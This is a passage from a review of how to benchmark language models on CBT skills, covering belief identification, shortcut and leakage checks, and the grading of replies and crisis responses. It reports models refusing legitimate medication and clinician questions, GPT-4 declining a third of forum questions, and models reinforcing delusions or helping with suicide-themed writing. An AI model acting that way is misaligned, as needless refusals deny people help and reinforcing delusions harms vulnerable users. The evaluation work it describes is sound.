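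The next two studies compared clinicians with an expert formulation, much as a benchmark compares a model with an answer key. *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation* (Kuyken, Fothergill and colleagues, 2005) reports a study in which 115 practitioners filled in Judith Beck's diagram for the same case. Beck supplied the reference version. The practitioners mostly matched it on descriptive details but did worse on the parts that required inference. The researchers rated only 44% of the formulations as at least good enough. More experienced and accredited practitioners did better overall, though Flinn and colleagues note that trainees agreed more often than accredited practitioners on the core belief "I'm unlovable".

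Dudley, Park and colleagues (2010), in *Rate of Agreement Between Clinicians on the Content of a Cognitive Formulation*, showed 82 clinicians a video of a person with delusional beliefs. Three experts provided the reference formulation. Agreement was again good on behaviour and emotions and poorer on core beliefs. Clinicians experienced in cognitive therapy agreed more with the experts, but those experienced in working with psychosis agreed less. Dudley and colleagues suggest that knowledge of psychosis may interfere. It's also possible that those clinicians noticed something the reference formulation left out.

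In both studies, fewer than a third of the items in the formulation reached 70% agreement, a common threshold for good reliability. These clinicians worked from a fuller case description or a video, so experts probably wouldn't agree much better on a few sentences from a stranger.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are doing a bad job. Flinn and colleagues cite the psychologist Gillian Butler, who argues that there is no one correct way to formulate a case and that different formulations may be equally valuable. They reply that treatment results could differ if clinicians target different beliefs, but very little research has tested this. They also cite the psychologist G. Terence Wilson, who argues that standard treatment manuals work at least as well as therapy built on an individual formulation. If he is right, a model's skill at naming core beliefs may matter less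 to patients than benchmark builders assume.

### Scoring a belief as a hypothesis

If competent clinicians give different answers, a test can accept more than one. For the husband with the suspicious wife, the tester might require "powerless" or "helpless", allow "trapped" without requiring it, and mark "immoral" as wrong. As with disputed distortion labels, this works only if several clinicians label each text and the tester keeps all their answers.

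The tester can also have the model assign a probability to each belief. Suppose ten clinicians name the main belief of the client who met Maya, and six choose unlovable, three helpless and one worthless. The tester can add up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the clinicians' shares. A model that answers 60%, 30% and 10% has an error of 0. A model that puts 100% on unlovable has an error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, and one that puts 100% on worthless has an error of 1.26. This scoring penalises certainty where clinicians disagree, which F1 on a fixed key can reward. It still measures agreement with clinicians, not the truth about the client.

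The test closest to therapy lets the model ask questions. A tester could give it the sentence about Maya and grade whether its next question would help to distinguish "unlovable" from "helpless". "What would it mean about you if she did find you boring?" would help, but "How long have you felt this way?" probably wouldn't. If the tester uses a simulated patient with an assigned belief, they can also check whether the model eventually finds it. With real clients, even agreement isn't conclusive, because some people accept any credible account of themselves, as Flinn and colleagues point out.

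Test builders can also choose the belief first and then write the text. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) describes a system called FORMA, which turns the cognitive model of a disorder into a network of components with weighted links. FORMA picks a version of the network for each imaginary patient, has a language model write a vignette, and checks that the vignette fits the network. The tester then knows the intended answer without asking annotators to infer it. But a vignette can fit the network and still contain too little for a reader to identify the belief, or make it too obvious. Clinicians would need to try identifying the beliefs in the vignettes before anyone used them to judge a model.

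### Tests of whole formulations

Recent systems do more than name a belief, but most tests of them don't show whether their formulations are right. CCDWiki, built by Zhang, Song and colleagues, works much as a therapist does. It stores each guess about the client with the client's own words for and against it. While a guess is provisional, the system may only advise the therapist model to explore it further. Once the guess has enough support, the system may advise testing the belief or trying to change it. It revises or drops guesses that later statements contradict.

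Zhang, Song and colleagues tried CCDWiki with eight therapist models on 22 simulated counselling cases and scored the replies on a scale for CBT skill. The average score rose for seven models and didn't change for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM4-9B improved from 2.59 to 3.43, but GPT-5.4 only from 3.78 to 3.83. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the models were given a short instruction to act as a CBT therapist when they used CCDWiki and no instruction when they didn't. GLM4-9B gained most on CBT focus, which the instruction alone might have improved. Zhang, Song and colleagues say that the scores don't directly measure whether the system accepted or dropped the right guesses.

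Other studies ask people to judge a finished formulation. In *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors*, a 2026 study, novice counsellors rated ChatGPT's formulations as comprehensive and coherent but only adequate in specificity. The specificity rating is worrying because a formulation can be coherent and still suit almost any anxious client. Novices may also find it hard to notice when a convincing formulation centres on the wrong belief.

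*A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations* compared ChatGPT with UK psychiatric trainees. An assessor judged whether ChatGPT or a trainee had written each of 24 formulations and was right about 14 (58%). Trainees had written 17 of them, so answering "trainee" every time would have scored 71%. The assessor clearly found the two hard to tell apart, but a formulation that resembles a trainee's can still be wrong about the patient.

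Models may also be better at organising information than at obtaining it. *The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 structured psychiatric cases well but did worse than physicians at in-depth interviewing. ChatGPT-4 is an old model, but tests that supply the whole case in advance can't show whether newer models interview better.

*CCD-CBT* (2026) tested a specially trained therapist model in conversations with 150 simulated clients, created by combining each of 50 case diagrams with three different attitudes to therapy. The model scored 4.74 for guided discovery, the skill of helping clients reach their own conclusions, while the next best model scored 4.61. Since each client comes from a known diagram, a tester could also stop the session after ten minutes, ask the model to identify the client's core belief and state its confidence, and compare the answer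 with the diagram.

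## Checking whether a model relies on surface wording

A client says, "He is going to leave me." If her partner has just booked a holiday for the two of them, the thought is probably fortune-telling. If he has signed the lease on a flat across town, she may be right. The sentence is the same in both cases, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the thought is distorted.

Wording can still predict the label in a test, because people who expect the worst often write "going to" and people who assume they know what others think often write "they must think". A model that has learned only these cues may score about as well as one that compares the thought with the facts, unless the test includes clients whose fears are accurate.

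### How far wording alone can go

COGNO, one of the earliest systems for classifying dysfunctional thoughts, relied on wording alone. Wiemer-Hastings, Janit and colleagues described it in 2004 in *Automatic classification of dysfunctional thoughts*. Its rules used cues such as verb tense, negation and grammatical person. They drew the rules from 149 thoughts and tested them on 112 others. According to Sage and colleagues, COGNO reached a macro F1 of 0.61 across ten types of distortion. But the thoughts were polished textbook examples, and the rules worked reliably for only some types.

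Later systems learned the cues from data. *Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text* (Shickel, Siegel and colleagues, 2019) used a method in which each word adds to or subtracts from the score for each distortion, and words that are rare in other texts count for more. It beat neural networks at sorting examples written by crowdworkers into 15 types, with an F1 of 0.68. A model that only counts single words gives "He left because I was angry" and "I was angry because he left" the same score, although only the first suggests personalization. The method probably did so well because people asked to write a should statement are likely to use the word "should".

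Phrase counting does less well on Therapist Q&A, but so do some language models. The dictionaries of one- and two-word phrases in *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* had a macro F1 of 0.38, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a small prompted language model, scored 0.37. The comparison favours the dictionaries, because they were built from messages labelled by the same annotators. Still, a score of about 0.38 on this dataset isn't evidence that a language model can do more than match phrases. The researchers reviewed a version of the dictionaries by hand and removed about 90% of the entries as off-topic, including "the bus" and "left leg".

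Experts can also choose the phrases. A panel of CBT specialists compiled a list of 241, in which "I am a" counts as a sign of labelling and "never" as a sign of all-or-nothing thinking. In *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues (2026) turned the list into 265 Dutch phrases and searched 71,148 helpline chats. They found at least one phrase in 22.2% of messages from people seeking help, 13.8% of counsellors' messages and 20.8% of ordinary Dutch sentences from the web. The counsellors probably didn't express distorted thoughts that often, since the list would match even a neutral sentence such as "I am a nurse". The researchers say that a match doesn't prove distortion and that future work should compare the matches with human labels.

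The English list has the same problem. In *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders*, 57.7% of 2.15 million Reddit posts contained at least one phrase from the list. After the researchers required more matches for the most common kinds of phrase, the list still flagged 29.8% of posts, while a trained language model flagged 3.1%. But both methods flagged more posts by people who reported a diagnosis than by people who didn't (44.5% against 28.5% for the list, and 9.4% against 2.5% for the model). Phrase counts can therefore be useful for comparing large groups, since false matches occur in both groups, but they are poor evidence about any one person's thinking.

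### Distortions without a telltale phrase

Some distortions leave few cues in a client's wording. A client with a mental filter may dwell on a snub and never mention a pleasant lunch. In the helpline chats, phrases for mind reading and fortune-telling were no more common among people seeking help than among counsellors. "She thinks" and "they know" are ordinary ways to talk about other people.

Phrases for personalization, such as "because I" and "my fault", were 20 times as common among people seeking help as among counsellors. Part of this gap may not reflect distortion, because counsellors have little reason to write about themselves. In earlier research cited by ten Thij and colleagues, pronouns didn't explain why people with depression used such phrases more often, but both groups in that research were writing their own social media posts.

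Word counts also do badly at naming the type of distortion in ordinary posts. *Automated cognitive distortion detection and classification of Reddit posts using machine learning*, a 2021 thesis, reported a best F-score of 0.71 for detecting a distortion but only 0.23 for naming its type.

Some of the errors in CBT-Bench don't seem to come from relying on surface wording. Llama-3.1-405B missed a should statement that a simple search for "should" would have caught, and Zhang and colleagues list insensitivity to such indicators among the main reasons for the model's errors. In another error, which looks more like a half-learned rule, the model chose personalization for a client who blamed a particular person other than themselves.

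A model is sometimes right to use a cue. In "A friend should always stop and talk", the words "should" and "always" express the rigid rule that makes the thought distorted, and a therapist would notice them too. The model makes a mistake when it still applies the label even though the facts or the rest of the sentence rule it out.

### Seven versions of one thought

A tester can find out what a model responds to by changing the wording and the facts separately. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* reprints an example from the Therapist Q&A definitions, in which friends visited when the writer's house was dirty and the writer concludes that "they must think I'm a slob!" The table lists six checks that use a slightly adapted version of this example.

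| Check | What the model reads | Answer that fits the facts | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "The house was a mess when my friends came over. They must think I'm a slob." | Mind reading | |
| Remove the marker | "The house was a mess when my friends came over. I'm a slob in their eyes now." | Mind reading | The label disappears |
| Put the marker in an undistorted thought | "My friends went to my old flat. They must think I still live there, because I forgot to tell them I'd moved." | No distortion | Mind reading |
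| Change the facts | "The house was a mess when my friends came over. All three told me, quite seriously, that I'm a slob. They must think I'm a slob." | No mind reading | The label stays |
| Undistorted control | "The house was a mess when my friends came over. I wish I'd tidied up first." | No distortion | Any distortion |
| New source | A teenager's forum post: "my mates saw my room today, they all think im disgusting" | Mind reading | The model misses it |
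| Reorder the labels | The original, with "mind reading" moved from sixth to first in the list of options | Mind reading | The answer changes |

Removing the marker without changing the thought is the hardest of these to do well. "There isn't a thing I get right" is a good substitute for "I never get anything right" because it drops the word "never" but keeps the exaggeration, which "I sometimes get things wrong" loses. At least two clinicians should label each version without seeing the original, and the tester should drop any version where their labels don't match the intended answer.

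The tester also needs to know how often the model changes its answer when the marker stays in place. One way is to run the original several times, since Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels for the same message could vary a good deal from run to run. Another is to reword the message but keep the marker, as in "My place was filthy when my friends visited. They must think I'm a slob." If the model drops the label as often after these rewrites as after rewrites that remove the marker, it is sensitive to rewording in general rather than to the marker in particular.

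Testers can check for over-labelling by putting the marker in an undistorted thought. *BAIT* (2026) found a similar fault in six models that marked passages in news articles likely to trigger readers' cognitive biases. For the three biases with the easiest surface cues, only 9.2% of the passages the models marked matched the annotators' choices, and another 60.8% contained nothing that any annotator had marked for any bias. For the other six biases, 26.9% matched. In one article, all six models marked a sentence as authority bias because it attributed a factual claim to a public health agency. News articles are very different from therapy, but testers could use the same method by asking a model to quote the words behind each distortion label.

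Changing the facts comes closest to testing what a therapist needs to know. A model might handle every rewording of the slob example because it detects the idea "people look down on me". If it still labels the thought "mind reading" when the facts are changed so that all three friends have said they look down on the client, it isn't comparing the idea with the evidence. A chatbot built on that model might lead the client to doubt something true.

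Reordering the labels needs no new annotation, and CBT-Bench already presents its labels as multiple-choice options. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) covers shortcuts based on both position and words. According to the survey, models can pick up word shortcuts from the worked examples in a prompt. If every example of mind reading in the prompt contains "they must think", the model can learn to treat that phrase as a cue for the label.

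### Scoring the altered versions

Plain accuracy gives too much credit on this kind of test. Suppose a program answers "mind reading" whenever it sees "they must think" and "no distortion" otherwise. It gets three of the seven versions of a thought right: the original, the undistorted control and the reordered list. A stricter score gives credit only if the model gets all seven right, so the program would score zero.

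Reporting the results of each check separately shows where a model goes wrong. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 original thoughts correctly but only 60 after the tester removes the markers, with 25 answers changing from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the markers made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as lopsided as 25 to 5 would happen less than once in a thousand times.

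The best evidence of understanding would be that the model gives the same label after rewording, drops it when the facts support the thought, and isn't affected by the order of the options. Even then, the model might have learned a subtler cue, such as a reported insult meaning "no mind reading". The tester should therefore change the facts in several ways. For example, the friends could send a rude text message in one version, and in another they could stop visiting and say the mess is the reason.

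### Texts from a new source

A model may pass all the checks on Therapist Q&A and still depend on how people write there. *Signs of Struggle* separated the effects of language and writing style by training models to detect distortion in the English messages, then testing them on other English messages, Dutch translations and posts by Dutch teenagers. The table gives weighted F1 for the fine-tuned models and for Llama 3.1 given only a prompt.

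| Method | English messages | Dutch translations | Dutch teenagers' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1, short prompt | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1, long prompt | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Translation lowered the fine-tuned models' scores only slightly, but on the teenagers' posts they did no better than guessing. The teenagers tended to explain less in their posts than the adults did in their messages. Some of the drop may also come from the labels, because the posts and the messages had different annotators. The posts' annotators had a kappa of 0.52 on the first 100 posts, and one of them then labelled the other 350 alone. Checking whether the labels contributed to the drop would require the same annotators to label samples from both sources.

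The longer of the two prompts, which included definitions and examples, raised Llama's score on the teenagers' posts by seven points but slightly lowered it on the English messages. A tester who tries only one prompt can't tell how much of a score is due to the prompt's wording.

Artificial text is a poor substitute for real text from a new source. The researchers had a language model rewrite the English messages in the style of the Dutch teenagers. XLM-RoBERTa trained on these rewritten messages scored 0.49 on the real posts. The best method that trained on both the English messages and some of the real posts scored 0.73.

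Scores can also look much better when the test includes synthetic texts. The phrase dictionaries that scored 0.38 on Therapist Q&A scored 0.85 on a larger set with 2,000 added GPT-4 texts. RoBERTa, an older language model, rose from 0.32 to 0.76. *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* points out that the 2,000 texts in effect have a single author, so a model may learn GPT-4's habits instead of signs of distortion. Sage and colleagues also list the larger set's labels as automated, which may make them easier to predict.

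Where the labels come from can affect which cues work. Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, studied this for detecting stress in posts, a simpler task than naming distortions. Hassan trained classifiers on features of style, such as sentence rhythm and negation, then added features based on short sequences of letters. This lowered macro F1 by 0.072 on posts labelled by people, but raised it by 0.020 on posts labelled automatically from signs such as the author's reported diagnosis.

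Hassan also replaced the words in the human-labelled posts with their parts of speech, and the style classifier kept about 95% to 99% of its performance. That may be fine for detecting stress, which can show in how someone writes. The same result would be a warning for a distortion classifier, because a text like "pronoun, verb, pronoun, adjective" omits what the friends did and what the client concluded from it. Testers could easily run this check on a distortion classifier.

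### Whether the model has seen the test

A model may also know the answers because it has trained on them. The original Therapist Q&A messages are public on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, but they would help a model only a little because they have no distortion labels. The files on the *CBT-Bench Dataset* page are a bigger risk because they include the labelled distortion and core-belief items. A developer who trains a model on Therapist Q&A and then tests it on CBT-CD may be using the same people's stories for both.

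Each CBT-CD item lists the situation and the thoughts separately, so a tester can delete the thoughts and still ask for the labels. In one item, a couple has postponed their wedding because the man's parents asked him to build them a house. The key lists all-or-nothing thinking, personalization and mind reading, which depend on the woman's thoughts, such as "His parents hate me." If the model often gives the exact combination in the key without the thoughts, it has probably seen the items before. It could also be guessing from the topic, so the tester should repeat the check with new stories about postponed weddings.

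New items give a more general test, but a lower score on them could mean that they are harder. An older model can serve as a control. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-405B before they released CBT-Bench, so that version can't have been trained on the labelled files. If its score falls by 5 points on the new items and a 2026 model's falls by 15, the extra 10-point drop suggests leakage. Both models need to be tested on the old and new items with the same prompt, and the new items need the same kind of experts and guidelines as the old ones.

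Leakage can also happen within a single study. *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* recommends a "cleaned" set of dictionaries that scored 0.58 on Therapist Q&A, up from 0.38 for the earlier version. But the researchers built the cleaned set from three models whose training texts overlapped with the test texts, a problem they acknowledge for an intermediate version that scored 0.68. The 0.38 is the safer guide to performance on new messages. Duplicates are another problem. In the larger set with the GPT-4 texts, "I couldn't handle the workload, I'm bad at my job" appears twice, once as overgeneralization and once as labelling. If one copy is in the training data and the other in the test data, a model that has memorized the first will get the second wrong.

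### Checks missing from CBT-Bench

Therapist Q&A has at least some undistorted messages, and *Signs of Struggle* tests transfer to a new source. For the distortion and core-belief sets in CBT-Bench, no one seems to have published a test for leakage or results with altered items, reordered labels or deleted thoughts. The ten labels in CBT-CD don't include "no distortion", so a tester would have to add undistorted controls.

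The checks would require little besides clinicians' time. Seven versions of 100 thoughts make 700 short questions for a model, but two clinicians would have to label the 600 that differ in more than the order of the options. A simpler first check for the core-belief sets could be to delete "I am unlovable" from the CBT-PC text that contains it, ask clinicians whether the label "unlovable" still fits the rest, and see whether the model agrees with them.

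## Grading single replies to a client

A model that has correctly labelled a client's thought still has to reply, and no answer key can list every good reply. One therapist might acknowledge the client's feelings and wait for more, while another might ask what evidence supports the thought. Testers therefore mark the model's reply against a written list of criteria or have a grader compare it with an expert's.

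### Comparing a reply with a textbook answer

CBT-DP, the third level of CBT-Bench, grades replies mainly by comparison. Its 156 exercises come from a 2022 training book by James Boswell and Michael Constantino, which trainee therapists use to rehearse replies to typical client remarks. The exercises cover ten skills, such as agreeing on goals, working with emotions and responding to resistance, at three levels of difficulty. Each pairs one client remark, tagged with an emotion such as "frustrated", with one reference reply.

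In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had three models answer every exercise in about as many words as the reference reply. An expert compared each model's reply with the reference, both overall and on four criteria specific to the skill. The two replies appeared side by side in random order, and the expert didn't know which was which. A score of 2 means the model's reply was much better, 0 means the two were about the same, and −2 means the reference was much better.

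In one exercise on resistance, a frustrated client tells the therapist to stop asking about "catastrophic thoughts", saying that catastrophes are wars and natural disasters. Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged the frustration but explained that catastrophizing also covers everyday exaggeration. The reference reply apologises for assuming the term would fit, and asks whether the client finds it useful to look at their thoughts at all. The expert scored the model's reply as follows.

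| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Steps away from the CBT agenda for a moment | −1 |
| Explores with empathy how the client experiences the treatment and the therapist | −1 |
| Validates the client's experience and doesn't challenge the resistance | 0 |
| Supports the client's autonomy and draws out their own motivation | −1 |

The 0 is surprising, because the model did challenge the client by defending the word.

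Across all the exercises, Llama-3.1-405B averaged −0.01, Llama-3.1-8B −0.22 and GPT-4o −0.32. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three models lag well behind humans, but Llama-3.1-405B scored almost the same as the textbook. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about one point, an average over 156 exercises has a margin of error of about ±0.16, so Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o would be behind the textbook by more than chance would explain. For a single skill, with about 15 exercises, the margin would be about ±0.5, so most of the differences between skills could be noise.

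These margins don't account for the grader's own preferences. A co-author graded a sample and explained the scores, and then one hired expert graded all 468 comparisons. Nobody knows how often another expert would have agreed. At three minutes per comparison and $60 an hour, having a second expert grade 100 of them would have cost about $300.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models had particular trouble with clients who resisted. Resistance is the only skill on which all three models scored below the reference on all four criteria. But in the expert's overall ratings for this skill, Llama-3.1-405B tied with the reference at 0.00, while Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.33 and GPT-4o scored −0.40. The three models had their lowest overall scores on three different skills, none of which was resistance.

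The models also did badly when a client mainly needed encouragement. In one beginner exercise, a client had promised to start conversations with new people at an event but managed only to say hello to one person. Llama-3.1-405B asked what had held the client back and suggested working out smaller steps. The reference reply treats the hello as significant progress and asks what it was like. Zhang and colleagues think that beginner exercises call for more empathy and less reasoning, which would explain why the models generally scored lower on them than on advanced ones. But the scores also depend on how good the reference replies are. If the advanced exercises were also harder for the people who wrote those replies, the replies may have been easier to match.

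### Why a list of criteria needs weights

The expert's overall verdict isn't simply an average of the scores on separate criteria. The table shows this for the 14 exercises in which the therapist explains to a client why CBT might help.

| Criterion | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the client's experience | 0.00 | −0.36 | −0.64 |
| Explains how CBT can address the problem | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
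| Instils hope | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Sets appropriate expectations | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| *Plain average of the four* | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| *Expert's overall verdict* | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.50 |

All three models beat the textbook on a plain average of the four criteria, but GPT-4o clearly lost to the textbook in the overall verdict, even though it explained CBT better. Giving validation about 85% of the weight and splitting the rest equally would come close to all three overall verdicts. The expert may have cared that much about validation, or may have marked replies down for something missing from the list. For example, GPT-4o tended to correct clients and use professional terms, and none of the four criteria covers jargon.

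A weighted list makes such priorities explicit. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, gives each criterion a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The score for a reply is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a model replies to the client in the corridor: "That must have stung. But you're mind reading. What else might explain why she didn't stop?" A tester might mark it like this:

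| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question that helps the client examine the thought | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Acknowledges the client's feelings | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Asks what happened before or after Maya passed | +2 | No | 0 |
| Tells the client that the thought is distorted | −4 | Yes | −4 |
| Claims to know why Maya didn't stop | −3 | No | 0 |

The positive points add up to 10, so the reply scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.40. A blander reply, "That must have stung. Had anything happened between you earlier?", earns 3 + 2 points and scores 0.50, although it leaves the client's thought unexamined. If the tester cut the penalty for naming the distortion from 4 points to 2, the first reply would score 0.60 and rank above the second. Because the weights can change the ranking, anyone comparing models on such a test needs to see them as well as the scores.

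Very different replies can also get the same score. A reply that does everything on the positive list but claims to know Maya's reasons scores 0.70. So does an otherwise flawless reply that never acknowledges the client's feelings. If a fault is so serious that no client should ever encounter it, the tester should report how often it occurs instead of letting good points cancel it out.

Criteria can be general or written for one conversation. "Shows empathy" applies to any reply, but graders may disagree about what counts. "Asks what happened before or after Maya passed" is much easier to check, but a model loses points if it asks an equally good question that the tester didn't think of. Testers can reduce this problem by describing what the question should achieve, as in "asks for information that could show whether the client is right", and giving the question about Maya as an example.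 HealthBench's instructions to graders allow for this, because they require a reply to meet every part of a criterion but not to include every item introduced by "such as" or "for example".

### Mental health conversations in HealthBench

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, but it doesn't label which ones concern mental health. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked these out for *HealthBench-Psych*. A language model screened the conversations, and three clinicians reviewed those it flagged as possibly relevant, mixed with 150 it had rejected. The clinicians weren't told which were which. They judged 9 of the 150 relevant, more than the researchers had agreed to accept, so the researchers searched the rejected conversations again. The final set has 610 conversations.

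Twenty models each wrote one reply to every conversation. Three of them, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also served as judges. Each judge decided separately whether a reply met each criterion, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

 

Kimi K2.6 came first with 0.627, while Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all scored between 0.610 and 0.624. Flathers and colleagues treat these five as tied because none of the ten pairwise differences among them remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test does separate weaker models from this group, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.512 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.176. No model came close to the maximum score, and the best result on the 119 conversations from HealthBench's hard set was 0.415.

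The criteria reward good answers to health questions, which is broader than skill in therapy. The largest group of conversations, 112 of the 610, concerns mental health around pregnancy and birth, and another 69 are about psychiatric medication. A model can do well on many of these by giving accurate information and asking for missing details. The few models with published scores on the whole of HealthBench also have similar scores on the mental health conversations. With the same judge, GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on the mental health conversations and 0.48 overall. These conversations may therefore mostly test how well a model answers health questions of any kind.

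Flathers and colleagues point out that some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. For example, Kimi K3 scored 0.568, which is lower than Kimi K2.6's score. They conclude that skill in mental health conversations doesn't automatically improve as models advance. To show that the drop is specific to mental health, they would need to compare the same models on the rest of HealthBench.

Refusals also lowered Claude Opus 5's score. The model refused to answer 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patients, and these scored near or below zero. Leaving them out raises its average from 0.620 to 0.631. A developer may have good reasons for a refusal, but grading against a list of things a reply should contain doesn't take those reasons into account.

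### OpenAI's broader test

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a mental health test, in September 2026. According to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI argues that most earlier tests focus on emergencies and use broad criteria fixed in advance. MentalHealthBench also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. OpenAI says such conversations call for accuracy, practical judgment and respect for people's agency.

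DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria. That would be about four criteria per conversation, so a single criterion can change a reply's score substantially, as the penalty for "mind reading" did in the example above.

The wider range of conversations is an advantage for anyone interested in ordinary support. But OpenAI chose the criteria and weights that define a good reply, and it also develops some of the models that people will compare on this test. Because the benchmark is open, other researchers can change the weights and see whether the models rank differently.

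### What a hundred professionals noticed

*CounselBench* used human graders on a much larger scale than CBT-DP. It took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous users. GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered every question, and the fourth answer was the therapist's reply with the most votes on the forum. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Five of them rated each answer, giving 2,000 evaluations, and they had to quote the passages that justified some of their ratings.

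| Measure | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 4.29 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.76 |
| Specificity to the person (1–5) | 4.63 | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Factual consistency (1–4) | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.52 |
| Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.64 |
| Ratings that flagged medical advice | 14% | 7% | 8% |

Llama 3.3 was best on everything except medical advice, which professionals flagged in its answers about twice as often as in the other models' answers. *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* (Tang, 2026) describes GPT-4 as the safest of the three, partly because about a third of its answers declined to help and recommended a professional. But GPT-4 also had the worst toxicity score. The toxicity scale covers dismissive as well as harmful language, and someone who has finally written down what is wrong may well find a refusal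 dismissive.

Tang reports that even Gemini, which scored lowest of the models on empathy, scored higher than the therapists. That doesn't mean Gemini would be more empathetic in a session. The therapists were writing informal forum posts before 2022, and forum users may have voted for advice that was useful but not especially warm.

Whether advice counts as a fault also depends on the role that the test gives the model. CounselBench's medical advice measure counts recommending a therapy technique as advice that only a licensed professional should give. In CBT-DP, the model plays the therapist, and one of the ten skills is assigning homework suited to the client. A reply that suggests keeping a record of upsetting thoughts could therefore count against a model in CounselBench and in its favour in CBT-DP. Both rules are reasonable, because a client in therapy has normally had an assessment,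 unlike a stranger on a forum.

For the second part of CounselBench, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke faults that had appeared in the first part. Nine models answered them, and experts checked each of the 1,080 answers for the fault its question was meant to provoke. The models recommended specific drugs, suggested therapies and guessed at diagnoses from very little information. Some answers were apathetic or judgmental, for instance calling a behaviour "not normal".

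These questions are useful for deciding which faults to fix first. They can't show how often users would meet a fault, because the professionals wrote them to provoke faults. They may also miss faults specific to newer models, since the professionals based them on answers from three older ones. A developer also can't safely leave the checking to a language model, because model judges in CounselBench overrated the answers and missed safety problems the experts had found.

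Ruishan Liu, a CounselBench researcher, says in Raffio's interview *Can AI be your therapist?* (2026) that high overall ratings didn't necessarily mean low safety risks. Problems sometimes appeared in answers that otherwise seemed empathetic and helpful.

### Why crisis responses need their own score

Tests of crisis responses check whether a model recognises danger, avoids making it worse and helps the person reach other people. In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results for 77 model versions talking to 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours it measured. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus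 4 and Gemini 2.5. They still sometimes helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. *K-Bench* (2026) also found that current models can do very well in long, high-risk conversations. But *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources.

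Doing well on these tests is different from being a good therapist. A reply that gives a helpline number and urges the person to call someone may be safe for a suicidal user, but it would be useless to the client Maya passed in the corridor. A skilled question about the evidence for a thought could help that client and dangerously delay help for someone who has already taken an overdose. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found a similar split across a much wider range of behaviour in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The ten models they tested differed by 38.6 percentage points in how often they avoided harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 points in how often they were helpful.

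An average score can almost completely hide a model's failures in crisis conversations. Only 19 of the 610 conversations in HealthBench-Psych are mainly about suicide or self-harm. If a model that normally scores 0.62 scored zero on all 19, its average would fall by 0.62 × 19 / 610, or about 0.02. That is no more than the margin of error on the leading models' scores. Testers should therefore report crisis conversations separately and set a minimum standard that a model must meet on them, however well it does elsewhere.

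## Rating whole sessions with scales made for human therapists

A model can write twenty replies that each earn a high grade and still run a poor session. "What else might explain why she didn't stop?" is a good question for the client whom Maya passed in the corridor, but if the therapist asks it four times in half an hour, it starts to sound like an interrogation. The model might also never agree with the client on what to work on, or spend 25 minutes on Maya and have no time left for homework. It might keep asking for evidence after the client has said that this makes them feel stupid.

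*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) was an early attempt to compare language models with human peer counsellors over whole CBT sessions. People who rate such sessions distinguish adherence, which means using the techniques a therapy prescribes, from competence, which Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson (2019) describe in *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools* as "doing the right thing in the right way". A chatbot can adhere to CBT by following a script and still not be competent at it.

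### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

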